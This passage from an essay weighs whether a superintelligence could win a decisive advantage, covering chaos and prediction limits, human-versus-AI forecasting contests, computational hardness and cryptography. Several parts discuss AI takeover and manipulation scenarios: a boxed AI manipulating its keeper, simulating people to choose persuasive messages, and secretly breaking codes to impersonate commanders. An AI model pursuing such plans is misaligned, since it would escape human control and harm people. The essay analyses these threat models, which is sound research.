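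He also expects opponents to copy or counter whatever works. In Ukraine, both sides quickly responded to drones with jamming and simple nets. Modern weapons destroy so much equipment that even a brilliantly led army would be limited by how fast factories could replace it. And a military victory doesn't guarantee a political one. The United States had ample military power in Afghanistan and Iraq, but it couldn't impose the kind of government it wanted in either country.

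These are good reasons to doubt that a somewhat smarter army would easily beat a prepared one. An extra knight can similarly let a strong grandmaster hold out against a far better chess engine. But these reasons apply less well to a superintelligence that can choose whether and when to fight. It could avoid the well-defended front and do research instead, or supply both sides until each depended on it. In the argument about factories, Weisiger also assumes that people will keep running them at roughly the present speed.

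Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan defend part of that assumption in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on the models' abilities. An army given a perfect plan for a new kind of unit would still have to recruit, train and supply it, and a government given a perfect plan for its economy would still have to carry it out.

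In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Dan Williams (2026) is broadly sympathetic to such doubts, but he argues that even the best of them dispute only how fast and how far AI will go, not the direction. If he is right, slow institutions could delay a decisive advantage by years without ruling it out.

A delay would help the weaker side only if it could use the time. If every country's army and industry adapted equally slowly, the leader would still be ahead when they had finished. But if the leader had to wait for its factories while rivals caught up with its models, its lead in knowledge could disappear before it produced any other advantage. AISI found in 2025 that models anyone could download were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones in cyber skills, and in its next comparison the gap was smaller. That comparison did not cover the jump that began with Claude Mythos Preview,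 and a system that improved itself in secret might gain a much longer lead. Still, few countries could build a weapons industry in 10 months, however good the designs were.

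## How far ahead can any intelligence predict?

A plan for gaining an advantage depends on predictions about what each step will achieve. The third premise of the finite-knowledge reply is that far more useful knowledge, including predictions like these, is available than humans have. Some of it may be out of reach for any intelligence, for reasons unrelated to Cantor.

The main argument that prediction has a limit comes from chaos, the exponential growth of small errors that also limits Ganguly's prediction horizon. Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos caps forecasting skill at a level no amount of intelligence can exceed. Every instrument has limited precision, every theory is only approximate outside the conditions in which people have tested it, and heat and quantum effects add noise. Chaos amplifies these errors until the forecast is worthless.

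When errors grow exponentially, the length of a forecast increases only logarithmically with the precision of the initial measurements. If errors double every day, halving the initial error adds one day to the forecast. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds about ten days, and measuring a million times more precisely adds about twenty.

### Twelve bounces

AI Impacts analyzes a simplified pinball table. Three disks, each with a radius of 2 cm, stand in a triangle with gaps of 5 cm between them. There is no friction, and the ball loses no speed when it bounces. The player wants to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

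Two balls heading for the same disk on parallel paths, a tiny distance *d* apart, hit its curved edge at slightly different points. If the disk has radius *R*, the directions the surface faces at those points differ by an angle of at least *d*/*R*. Bouncing doubles this difference, so the balls' paths then diverge at an angle of at least 2*d*/*R*. After crossing a gap of length *L*, the balls are at least 2*Ld*/*R* apart, which is 5*d* for this table. Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five.

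| Initial error | Bounces until the error exceeds 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 2 |
| 1 thousandth of a millimetre | 7 |
| 1 millionth of a millimetre | 11 |
| The width of an atom (1 ten-millionth of a millimetre) | 12 |

After 12 bounces, an error the width of an atom has grown to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next disk. Measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the prediction by only about four bounces.

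AI Impacts treats 12 bounces as an absolute limit, partly because of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which the more exactly a ball's position is fixed, the less exact its velocity can be. That limit seems too strict, because a real pinball weighs about 80 grams, and for such a heavy object the principle allows a precision roughly ten million times finer than an atom's width. The jiggling of atoms in the ball and the disks would limit prediction long before the uncertainty principle did. But even a player who reached the quantum limit could predict only about ten more bounces.

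Some features of a chaotic system can still be predicted. We can't forecast whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next year, but we can predict that July will be warmer than January. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might find statistical patterns like this that people have missed. They add that in some chaotic systems even the statistics change unpredictably, or depend on exactly how the system started.

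### The limit for weather

Weather is their standard example. In 2023, they put the useful range of forecasts at about ten days, after which historical averages do better. Meteorologists have long believed that no forecast of a particular day's weather could reach much beyond two weeks. The reason comes from Edward Lorenz, who argued in 1969 that the smallest errors in the atmosphere grow fastest, so each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the last. If the first improvement adds four days, the second two, the third one and so on, the total never reaches eight days. Under those conditions, the returns to better measurement would be worse than logarithmic, which is a stricter limit than the pinball table's.

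Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenge the two-week limit in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They used GraphCast, an AI weather model, to forecast the weather of 2020, compared the forecasts with what had happened, and slightly adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error. Repeating this many times cut the ten-day error by 86% on average. In a smaller set of runs with longer adjustments, forecasts of large-scale weather patterns stayed useful for 27.5 days.

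Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments relied on knowing the weather that followed. The adjustments also partly made up for GraphCast's faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting conditions to a different model, Pangu-Weather, its error at four days fell by only 21%, against 62% for GraphCast. Still, no starting conditions should have worked for so long if small errors always ruined a forecast within two weeks. The experiment suggests that the limit for large-scale patterns may be further away than meteorologists thought, but it doesn't show how anyone could reach it.

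*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes the accuracy of AI weather models to their training data, which leave out small, fast movements of the air. The models learn how these movements usually affect the large ones, without picking up the errors that they would add. The researchers tested this in a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. An AI model given only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, predicted them about seven times as accurately as a model given everything. Similarly, the version of Pangu-Weather that moves forward a day at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, compared with 2.0 days for the version that moves an hour at a time, although taking 24 times as many steps may also add errors.

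So a forecaster can sometimes predict further ahead by ignoring detail. But a model that doesn't reproduce the rapid growth of small errors can't show how far ahead the real atmosphere is predictable. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather* (2026) reports that four newer models also struggle to reproduce the rapid early growth of very small errors.

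Past estimates of what forecasters could achieve deserve some suspicion. Hassanzadeh and colleagues mention one that implied that forecasting the weather from past records alone would take about 10³⁰ years of data. But today's AI models learn from about 40 years of it and beat the best physics-based models on many measures.

AI has clearly improved hurricane forecasts. AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026) that Google DeepMind's three-day forecasts are as good, on average, as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Michael Lowry found in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026) that the model predicted storms' paths five days ahead up to 30% better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, but was no better at predicting their strength.

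Predicting even one day further ahead can matter a great deal in a conflict. In June 1944, the Allies needed only a short-range forecast, and their forecasters saw a brief break coming in the bad weather over the English Channel. The Germans, who had fewer observations from the Atlantic, expected the storms to continue, and several of their commanders were away when the Allies landed in Normandy.

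### Steering instead of predicting

Chaos does not rule out successful planning, since people in a chaotic world have landed on the Moon and kept research stations running in Antarctica. To show that a superintelligence could plan little better than people, one would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities worth finding, which seems unlikely because they keep finding more.

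Skilled people also avoid relying on forecasts they can't make. As AI Impacts notes, professional pinball players avoid the part of the table where the ball bounces unpredictably. They catch the ball on a flipper, aim at a ramp that scores well, and wait for the ball to return. A planner can likewise choose methods whose results are easy to predict.

Steering can also replace prediction. Suppose a player could nudge the ball after every bounce, putting it back on course to within a thousandth of a millimetre. That precision lasts seven bounces without nudges, but with them the error never exceeds five thousandths of a millimetre. The player could keep the ball between the disks indefinitely without predicting more than one bounce ahead.

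The same goes for plans with many steps. If a plan has 20 steps and each works nine times out of ten, the whole plan works about 12% of the time. If the planner can notice each failure and retry that step once, with the same odds, the plan's chance of success rises to 82%.

To steer a system, a planner has to keep observing and adjusting it. AI Impacts points out that anyone trying to control the weather would have to adjust their methods every day as new errors grew. A superintelligence that lost its connection to a factory or an army would lose this kind of control over it. People, unlike pinballs, can also act to counter the planner's steering.

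Chaos rules out plans in which a superintelligence takes one small action and relies on a long chain of events to reach its goal. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes an AI locked in a box that says something to its keeper, who then speaks to the next person in a slightly different tone of voice. This starts a chain of events that no human could follow and that ends with "nanofactories" powerful enough to kill everyone. The AI makes no corrections after its first remark, and the chain would pass through a chaotic system somewhere, so no intelligence could predict the outcome.

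### Predicting and manipulating people

Heninger and Johnson think the human brain may be one of these systems. Single neurons and small neural networks behave chaotically in some conditions and regularly in others. When neurons are chaotic, small differences typically grow large in less than a second, according to AI Impacts. Even the most accurate copy of someone's brain that physics allows would soon stop behaving exactly like the original. Heninger and Johnson conclude that some human behaviour is probably unpredictable in principle, which would make people harder to manipulate.

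This would be a problem for a superintelligence that wanted to test thousands of messages on a simulation of a particular person and send the one that worked. But it could test each message many times and choose the one that worked most often. AI Impacts replies that such a simulation may be impossible, because if chaos carries tiny disturbances from molecules up to neurons and from neurons up to behaviour, a modeller may not be able to safely leave out any level of detail. Neuroscientists don't know whether chaos does this in the brain as a whole.

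Manipulators have never needed to simulate anyone's neurons. A swindler who writes to 100,000 people doesn't have to know who will reply. If one in a thousand does, he has 100 victims. In a conversation, he can also steer the other person by watching how they react and changing his approach. The chaos argument is strongest against precise, long-term control of one chosen person, and much weaker against ordinary fraud, bribery or propaganda on a large scale. AI Impacts suggested looking at the most effective brainwashing people have done to each other as a rough guide to what is possible, but had not done so.

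### Does planning for the long term reward intelligence?

Barak and Edelman make a similar argument about strategy in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. They accept that AI will surpass people in many technical fields, but think greater intelligence helps less the further ahead a plan reaches. A sophisticated weather model is much better than a simple one at forecasting tomorrow's weather but hardly better at forecasting next month's, and they expect the same of forecasts about companies and countries.

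Barak and Edelman ask us to imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and one run entirely by AI. Both have excellent engineering, so the all-AI firm is ahead only if its chief executive makes better long-term decisions. They doubt that this lead would be large. They think an AI trying to take over the world would face people with powerful AI tools of their own, so it would need an advantage in long-term decision-making, where intelligence helps least.

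Part of their evidence comes from tests that the Swedish army gave to recruits. The figures show how far the average man in each occupation scored above the average recruit, in standard deviations (about one man in six scores more than one standard deviation above average):

| Occupation | Cognitive score |
|---|---|
| Doctors | +1.2 |
| Economists | +1.0 |
| Lawyers and judges | +0.9 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | +0.85 |
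| Members of parliament | +0.7 |
| Mayors | +0.6 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | +0.6 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | +0.4 |

Barak and Edelman argue that if intelligence were the key to leading a large organisation, its leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean. But these leaders score below doctors, even though the chief executives of large firms earn three times as much as doctors do.

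AI Impacts accepts that extra intelligence helps less when events are chaotic, but offers another explanation for the Swedish scores. Leaders may need other qualities, such as charisma, and firms that look for charisma will settle for somewhat less intelligence. The table also shows that chief executives of larger firms score higher, which is odd if intelligence matters less as decisions become more far-reaching. And we can't learn much from differences among Swedish men about a system far outside the human range.

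One reader of the essay pointed out that an AI needs to find only one long-term strategy that works, so showing that most fail isn't enough. Another said that science depends on long-term plans too, while many chief executives are thinking about the next quarter. Richard Hamilton, for example, worked out how one might prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about the shapes of three-dimensional spaces, long before Grigori Perelman proved it.

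Barak and Edelman also leave out speed. Suppose nobody can usefully forecast politics more than a year ahead. A project that takes people five years is then a gamble, because the world may have changed by the time they finish. A superintelligence that could do the same work in three months would finish well within the year it could predict, so it wouldn't need to forecast further ahead than its rivals. It could also carry out a long-term plan as a series of short ones, checking the result of each before starting the next.

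### What people can learn to predict

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016) reviews research on human expertise to find out how close people are to the limits of prediction. Experts improve when their field contains stable patterns and they find out quickly whether they were right. Weather forecasters, chess players and livestock judges work under these conditions. Stockbrokers, parole officers and intelligence analysts largely lack them and improve little with experience.

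Some fields may be unpredictable. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein put long-term political forecasting among them. They argue that the twentieth century would have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but that nobody can say how. They treat warfare differently, as a field where skill improves the odds of success but can't guarantee it.

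The best evidence that most people predict less accurately than is possible comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments. Entrants estimated probabilities, such as the chance that Greece would still be in the European Union on a certain date. Tetlock scored them with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors. If someone gives an event an 80% chance and it happens, the errors are 0.2 for "yes" and 0.2 for "no", so the score is 0.2² + 0.2², or 0.08. A perfect score is 0, and always guessing 50% scores 0.5. At the end of the first year, the best forecasters, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, averaged 0.25, against 0.37 for the others. They were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead.

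That last result is hard to explain if most of the errors came from chaos. If errors in political forecasts grew tenfold every 100 days, forecasting 200 days further ahead would take information 100 times as precise. The superforecasters didn't have such information, and many of them worked from public sources for a few hours a day. They did better by thinking more carefully about the information available to them, so the other forecasters must have been well below the highest accuracy possible. This doesn't show whether the superforecasters were below it too.

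Sotala thinks an AI could predict better than people, who can usually keep track of only about three causes at once when they imagine how a situation will develop. An AI could keep track of far more. He also notes that better tools can make a field predictable, as meteorology did for the weather. He concludes that the limits on prediction are real but don't constrain AI much in practice. The evidence that the limits are real is good, but the claim that they don't constrain AI much was a guess in 2016, because no AI could yet compete with good forecasters.

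### Forecasting tournaments between people and AI

Now several can. The forecasting website Metaculus holds regular contests between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots. In spring 2026 the teams competed on 99 questions about business, politics, technology and other subjects, and the bots couldn't see the professionals' answers. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average lead per question in each contest so far:

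| Contest | Professionals' lead over the bots, in points |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | 8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | 17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | 20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The points are logarithmic. A lead of 20 points means roughly that when the bots gave the actual outcome a probability of 50%, the professionals gave it 61%. With a lead of 0.26 points, the professionals gave it 50.1%. Wilson calculates that the smaller lead could easily be due to chance. Still, four of the ten professionals beat every bot in summer, down from nine in spring.

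Other contests give similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters on the institute's own set of questions. But the human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute has to estimate how the superforecasters would have done on newer questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with a company that makes AI forecasters, says he thinks language models now come close to the best human forecasters. A year earlier, he had written that they couldn't compete. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) reports that AI systems took first and second place in September in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest that no AI had won before.

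Before these results, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They expected the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. They think people are already close to the limit at both tasks, because so much of the remaining error is unavoidable.

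The tournament results so far are consistent with their forecasting claim. In spring 2026 the bots were slightly ahead on questions with numerical answers and slightly behind on the others, though there were too few questions of each type to be sure of either difference. The persuasion claim is harder to test, since an experiment would require talking people into harming themselves. It also doesn't cover people who act in their own interest, as Mir Jafar did when he betrayed the ruler of Bengal.

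### A ceiling or a passing stage?

If AI matched people at prediction, that would not show that people are close to the limit. AI would stop improving at that point if they were, but it would also match them for a while if it were going to surpass them. Chess programs were about as good as the world champion in the late 1990s, and that level turned out not to be a ceiling. The gap on Metaculus changed too little between spring and summer to show whether the bots were still improving.

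Forecasting scores can't show how far ahead any intelligence could predict, because they only compare forecasters with each other. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise. Checking whether events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time doesn't reveal the limit either. Someone with better information might be able to divide those events into two equal groups, one with a 95% chance and one with a 45% chance. The two forecasters would both be right about the percentages, but the second would know much more.

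A clear lead for AI over the professionals, repeated on new questions, would show that people were not at the ceiling. If several generations of much more capable models failed to gain such a lead, a ceiling would become the better explanation. Establishing either result would take more questions than Metaculus has been using. In spring, with 99 questions, the uncertainty was about 3.6 points in each direction. Reducing it to one point would take around 1,300 questions.

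Researchers could also average the two teams' forecasts. If the average did clearly better than either team alone, each team would have to know something the other didn't, so neither could be at the limit. If it did no better, that would be weaker evidence that they had reached the limit, because both teams might be missing the same things.

The record of forecasts about AI suggests that even the best forecasters have room to improve. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. Last summer they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of 2026. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, and in November, Alpöge released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis,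 that he had found with Claude. One surprise proves little, but forecasters can correct for errors that keep going in the same direction, and chaos would produce errors in both.

A planner also needs to predict the effects of possible actions, such as whether a government would fall if someone cut off its oil. These tournaments mostly leave out such conditional questions. Alexander reports that AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year ago. The experts he spoke to think that AI has improved since but is still behind the best people. To measure how well AI understands causes, the institute is using *Freeciv*, an empire-building computer game in which researchers can return to a saved position, change one decision and see what difference it makes. Nobody can do that with a real country, so a superintelligence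 would have to work out the effects of rare events such as wars and coups from the few that have happened.

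## How do hard computations and missing data limit useful knowledge?

Like chaos, hard computations and missing data can put useful knowledge out of reach. Some questions have definite answers that a computer could find in principle, but not within the age of the universe. Other questions remain open because nobody has made the observations that would settle them. If either problem affected most of the knowledge that decides conflicts, the third premise of the finite-knowledge reply would be false.

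### Exponential cost

Suppose a quartermaster has to make a number of yes-or-no decisions about a supply operation, under rules such as "travel by night, or avoid the bridge, or bring an escort". Each rule mentions three decisions, and at least one of them has to go the way the rule says. Computer scientists call the question of whether any set of decisions satisfies every rule 3-SAT. The obvious method is to try every combination, but each extra decision doubles their number. A computer that checks a trillion combinations a second would need these times:

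| Decisions | Combinations | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 1 second |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 13 days |
| 80 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 38,000 years |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 billion years |

If each added decision doubles the work, a computer a million times faster could handle only 20 more decisions in the same time, because 2²⁰ is about a million. Extra computing power therefore helps as little with such problems as extra precision does in a chaotic system.

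A better method can save far more time than a faster computer. Long before 2026, researchers had algorithms for 3-SAT that take roughly 1.308ⁿ steps for *n* decisions instead of 2ⁿ. With 100 decisions, that is under 500 billion steps, or about half a second instead of 40 billion years. So a superintelligence would gain most by finding better methods, but whether they exist is a mathematical fact that intelligence can't change.

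### What mathematicians have proved about hard problems

Checking whether a proposed set of decisions obeys all the quartermaster's rules is easy, even if finding one that does is hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time when the answer is "yes". P is the class of problems that a computer can also solve in polynomial time. 3-SAT is "NP-complete", which means that a polynomial-time method for solving it would give one for every problem in NP. If P = NP, a computer could efficiently find a proof of any theorem, as long as the proof wasn't too long.

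Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), computer scientist Lance Fortnow lists the question among those AI hasn't solved. He still thinks it requires techniques that AI won't come up with on its own, but he has given up predicting what AI will prove next. In 2022 he failed to imagine that AI models would be finding proofs themselves within five years.

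Mathematicians have proved that some games are hard to solve, without relying on any conjecture. In 1981, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein showed that the time needed to determine who wins from an arbitrary position on an *n*-by-*n* chessboard grows faster than any fixed power of *n*. They showed how to turn any problem that can be solved in exponential time into a chess position. A fast method for chess would therefore solve all such problems quickly, which the time hierarchy theorem rules out. Because the result concerns ever larger boards, it sets no limit on play on the ordinary board, where engines beat all human players without playing perfectly.

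### Hard problems with easy cases

These theorems and conjectures concern the worst cases, and real problems are often much easier. Modern programs for 3-SAT and similar problems solve many industrial cases with millions of variables. They make a few guesses and follow the consequences until two rules conflict. Then they identify which guesses caused the conflict and add a new rule forbidding that combination. One such rule can eliminate a vast number of combinations of values.

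Finding the shortest route through many cities is another example. The best known general method takes about 2ⁿ steps for *n* cities. For 85,900 cities, the number of steps has 25,859 digits. Yet in 2006 a team of mathematicians found a route through 85,900 points from a chip design and proved that it was the shortest. Finding a route that is good enough can take less work. If distances behave as they do on a map, a simple method from the 1970s guarantees a route at most 50% longer than the shortest.

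Good approximations can also be hard to compute. Suppose we want to divide the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A method from 1995 always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes the result as implying that, for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to find approximations even slightly better than those one of the field's main tools can find. For the network problem, doing better than 87.8% in every case is therefore at least as hard as 3-SAT. But a planner with one particular network might still find an almost perfect division.

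Quantum computers don't remove all of these limits either, even in typical cases. In November an AI proved a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that the conjecture rules out certain very large quantum speedups for yes-or-no questions about huge amounts of random data.

### Ceilings that rested on conjectures

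Computer scientists could not prove that better methods were impossible for most everyday problems, so they assumed it. Fortnow wrote in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that the field lacked the tools to prove strong lower bounds (the minimum resources that any possible method needs). He thought researchers were unlikely to disprove these assumptions soon, but AI disproved several of them in October 2026.

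Two of these concerned simple tasks. 3SUM is the task of deciding whether any three of *n* given numbers add up to zero, and all-pairs shortest paths is the task of finding the shortest distance between every two of *n* places. The textbook methods take about *n*² and *n*³ steps, respectively. After decades of work had brought only tiny savings, many researchers assumed that nobody could lower either exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered them to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Claude discovered the algorithm, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who had tried similar approaches without success, simplified and strengthened it.

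In practice, these changes are tiny. For an input of a billion numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves 1.6% of the steps. The input would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers for the change to halve the steps. Both figures ignore the new method's overheads, which could easily cancel the savings.

The new algorithm matters mainly because it led to faster methods for other problems. Researchers had linked many of these problems to 3SUM and shortest paths by "reductions", which convert one problem into another. If problem A converts easily into problem B, a fast method for B gives a fast method for A. Because nobody could speed up A, researchers had treated these links as evidence that B was hard. Once Claude found a faster method for one such B, the same links gave faster methods for a whole group of problems whose limits had looked separate, including one that biologists use to compare RNA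 structures.

A small first improvement can also lead to larger ones. The schoolbook method for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers takes about *n*³ steps. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to 2.81 in 1969, and others kept lowering it for decades. OpenAI lowered it to 2.25 in October 2026, then proved in November that it can go no lower, according to Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*. Many of his colleagues had been extremely confident that the true value was 2. The same week, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic version of P ≠ NP that researchers had regarded since the 1970s as a warm-up to the original problem (Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives both bounds). So AI has proved some conjectured limits and removed others.

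### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

One of the assumptions that fell was about 3-SAT itself. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, states that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, for some fixed *c* above zero. Under this hypothesis, each extra decision multiplies the work by at least some fixed factor, on average. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced on 26 October 2026 that this is false. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later, with an algorithm that an internal Claude model had found without human input. Both run in a time of about

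2^(*O*(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)),

where *O* hides a constant. The exponent still grows with *n*, but more slowly than any fixed multiple of it.

These algorithms would be useless to the quartermaster. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's best version tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and rules. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, improved Anthropic's version and found that, for problems with as many rules as variables, it would start to beat older methods at about 2⁴²⁰ rules. That is about a million times the 10¹²⁰ bits that Lloyd estimates the universe could register. Majdoddin also proved that for 3-SAT in general, no algorithm in a broad class that includes Anthropic's could beat older methods below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

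The theory built on the hypothesis mostly survived as well. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) returns to a weaker assumption from 1990, which allows algorithms slightly faster than exponential but rules out any that takes only 2^(*n*^*c*) steps for a fixed *c* below 1, such as 0.99. It shows that many of the old lower bounds still follow from this assumption, with exponents only very slightly smaller. The new algorithms also give no speedup for finding the shortest route through *n* cities, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables (Computational Complexity, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026).

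None of this proves that 3-SAT has no practical method. In 2016, an argument that a superintelligence could never do better than *n*² or 2^(*cn*) would have relied on an unproven assumption. But the refutations so far have hardly changed what a computer can do in an hour, so there is little evidence that all such limits will turn out to be wrong.

### Codes

Cryptographers need problems that are hard in typical cases, not just in the worst ones, because a code is useless if most of its keys are easy to find. Some of the newest codes, designed to resist quantum computers, use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point closest to a given location is easy with the secret key and extremely hard without it. "Structured" lattices follow an algebraic pattern that makes codes more efficient but might also help an attacker.

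On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits this pattern. For certain structured lattices, it takes *n*^(*O*(log *n*)) steps, where *n* measures the size of the pattern. This running time, called quasi-polynomial, grows far more slowly than exponential time. For example, when *n* doubles from 256 to 512, *n*^(log₂ *n*) rises from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹, while 2ⁿ rises from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹².

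But the *O* hides large constants. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the smallest keys in the two current US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Older attacks need fewer operations, and even those are far beyond practical reach. The standards also get stronger by adding components while keeping *n* at 256, so it doesn't help much that the attack's running time grows slowly with *n*. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, thinks users would take a bigger risk by rushing to replace their keys and making a mistake.

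The panel still expects the attack to improve soon. Anthropic says the result lowers its long-term confidence in structured lattices, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026). But Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthened the case for them.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an earlier attack of the opposite kind, on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages. According to The Hacker News (2026), about 60 hours of work by Claude Mythos Preview reduced the computation needed to recover the smallest kind of key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ units. At a trillion units a second, recovering the key would take a quarter of a second instead of seven months. Yet the attack still takes exponential time, and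 the larger HAWK keys remain impractical to break. Judging whether a code is safe requires calculating how much computation it takes to break an actual key, because the growth rate alone can mislead in either direction.

Hard computations can protect a weaker side. If an attacker can only try every key, one extra bit in the key doubles the attacker's work and adds almost nothing to the user's. Adding 20 bits therefore offsets a rival's millionfold advantage in computing power. But nobody has proved that any commonly used encryption method is secure, and such a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. A superintelligence that found a practical attack and kept it secret could read its rivals' plans, steal their money and impersonate their commanders.

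Fortnow asks what anyone could do if P = NP, apart from breaking codes, that they can't already do by other means, and he thinks we are running out of examples. That may be too optimistic, but it suggests that computational hardness protects secrets better than it blocks other useful work.

### What observations do not contain

No amount of computation can break a one-time pad, an old kind of code. The sender shifts each letter of a message by a random amount, using a key that is as long as the message and never used again. If an eavesdropper intercepts five letters, every five-letter message is equally compatible with them, because one key turns them into NORTH and another into SOUTH. The intercepted text doesn't contain enough information to identify the message, whereas with an ordinary code it usually does, and the difficulty is extracting it.

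A theorem called the data processing inequality makes this general. Let *X* be something we want to know, *Y* our observations, and *f*(*Y*) anything we work out from the observations alone. Then

*I*(*X*; *f*(*Y*)) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*),

where *I* is the number of bits by which the second item reduces uncertainty about the first. Reasoning can make information usable, but can't add any.

How much this limits a superintelligence depends on how much information ordinary observations contain. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 story "That Alien Message" suggests they contain a great deal. In the story, humans receive a slow series of images from outside their universe and, after long study, learn enough to outwit the much slower beings there. Yudkowsky adds that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though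 it might still prefer Newton's theory.

Critics object that three frames can't establish a law of gravity. Suppose the apple has fallen 0, 1 and 4 units in the first three frames. The distances might be squares, which would make the next one 9. But they also fit (3ᵗ − 1)/2 for *t* = 0, 1 and 2, which would make it 13. A fourth frame can settle which is right, but reasoning about the first three numbers alone can't. Relativity's prediction for an apple falling one metre differs from Newton's by less than a billionth of a metre, which no webcam could detect.

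Both sides are partly right, because thinking of a hypothesis is different from knowing that it's true. A superintelligence might think of the right theory after very few observations, and prefer it because it is simple. That would save a lot of time, since it would know which observation to make next, but it would still have to make that observation.

The example is also artificial, because an AI that has read the internet can look up relativity instead of deducing it from an apple. It will also have read far more than any person could, and may find connections between results that nobody has read together. Missing data matter more when nobody has recorded the relevant facts, such as what a new compound does in the body. If a drug harms one patient in 10,000, a trial needs about 30,000 patients for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. An AI could avoid such a trial only by predicting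 the harm from what is already known about chemistry and biology.

### Simulating molecules

Physicists know the equations that govern ordinary chemistry, so in principle a powerful enough computer could replace many experiments. But the size of the exact calculation grows exponentially with the number of electrons. To describe one electron on a coarse grid with 10 points in each direction, a computer needs a number for each of 1,000 points. For two electrons, it needs a number for every pair of positions, or a million. A water molecule has 10 electrons, which would take 10³⁰ numbers. Electrons are interchangeable, which reduces the total to about 10²⁶, still far more than any computer can store. For caffeine, with 102 electrons, even the reduced total exceeds Lloyd's 10¹²⁰ bits.

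Chemists use approximations instead:

| Method | Effect of doubling the size of the molecule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
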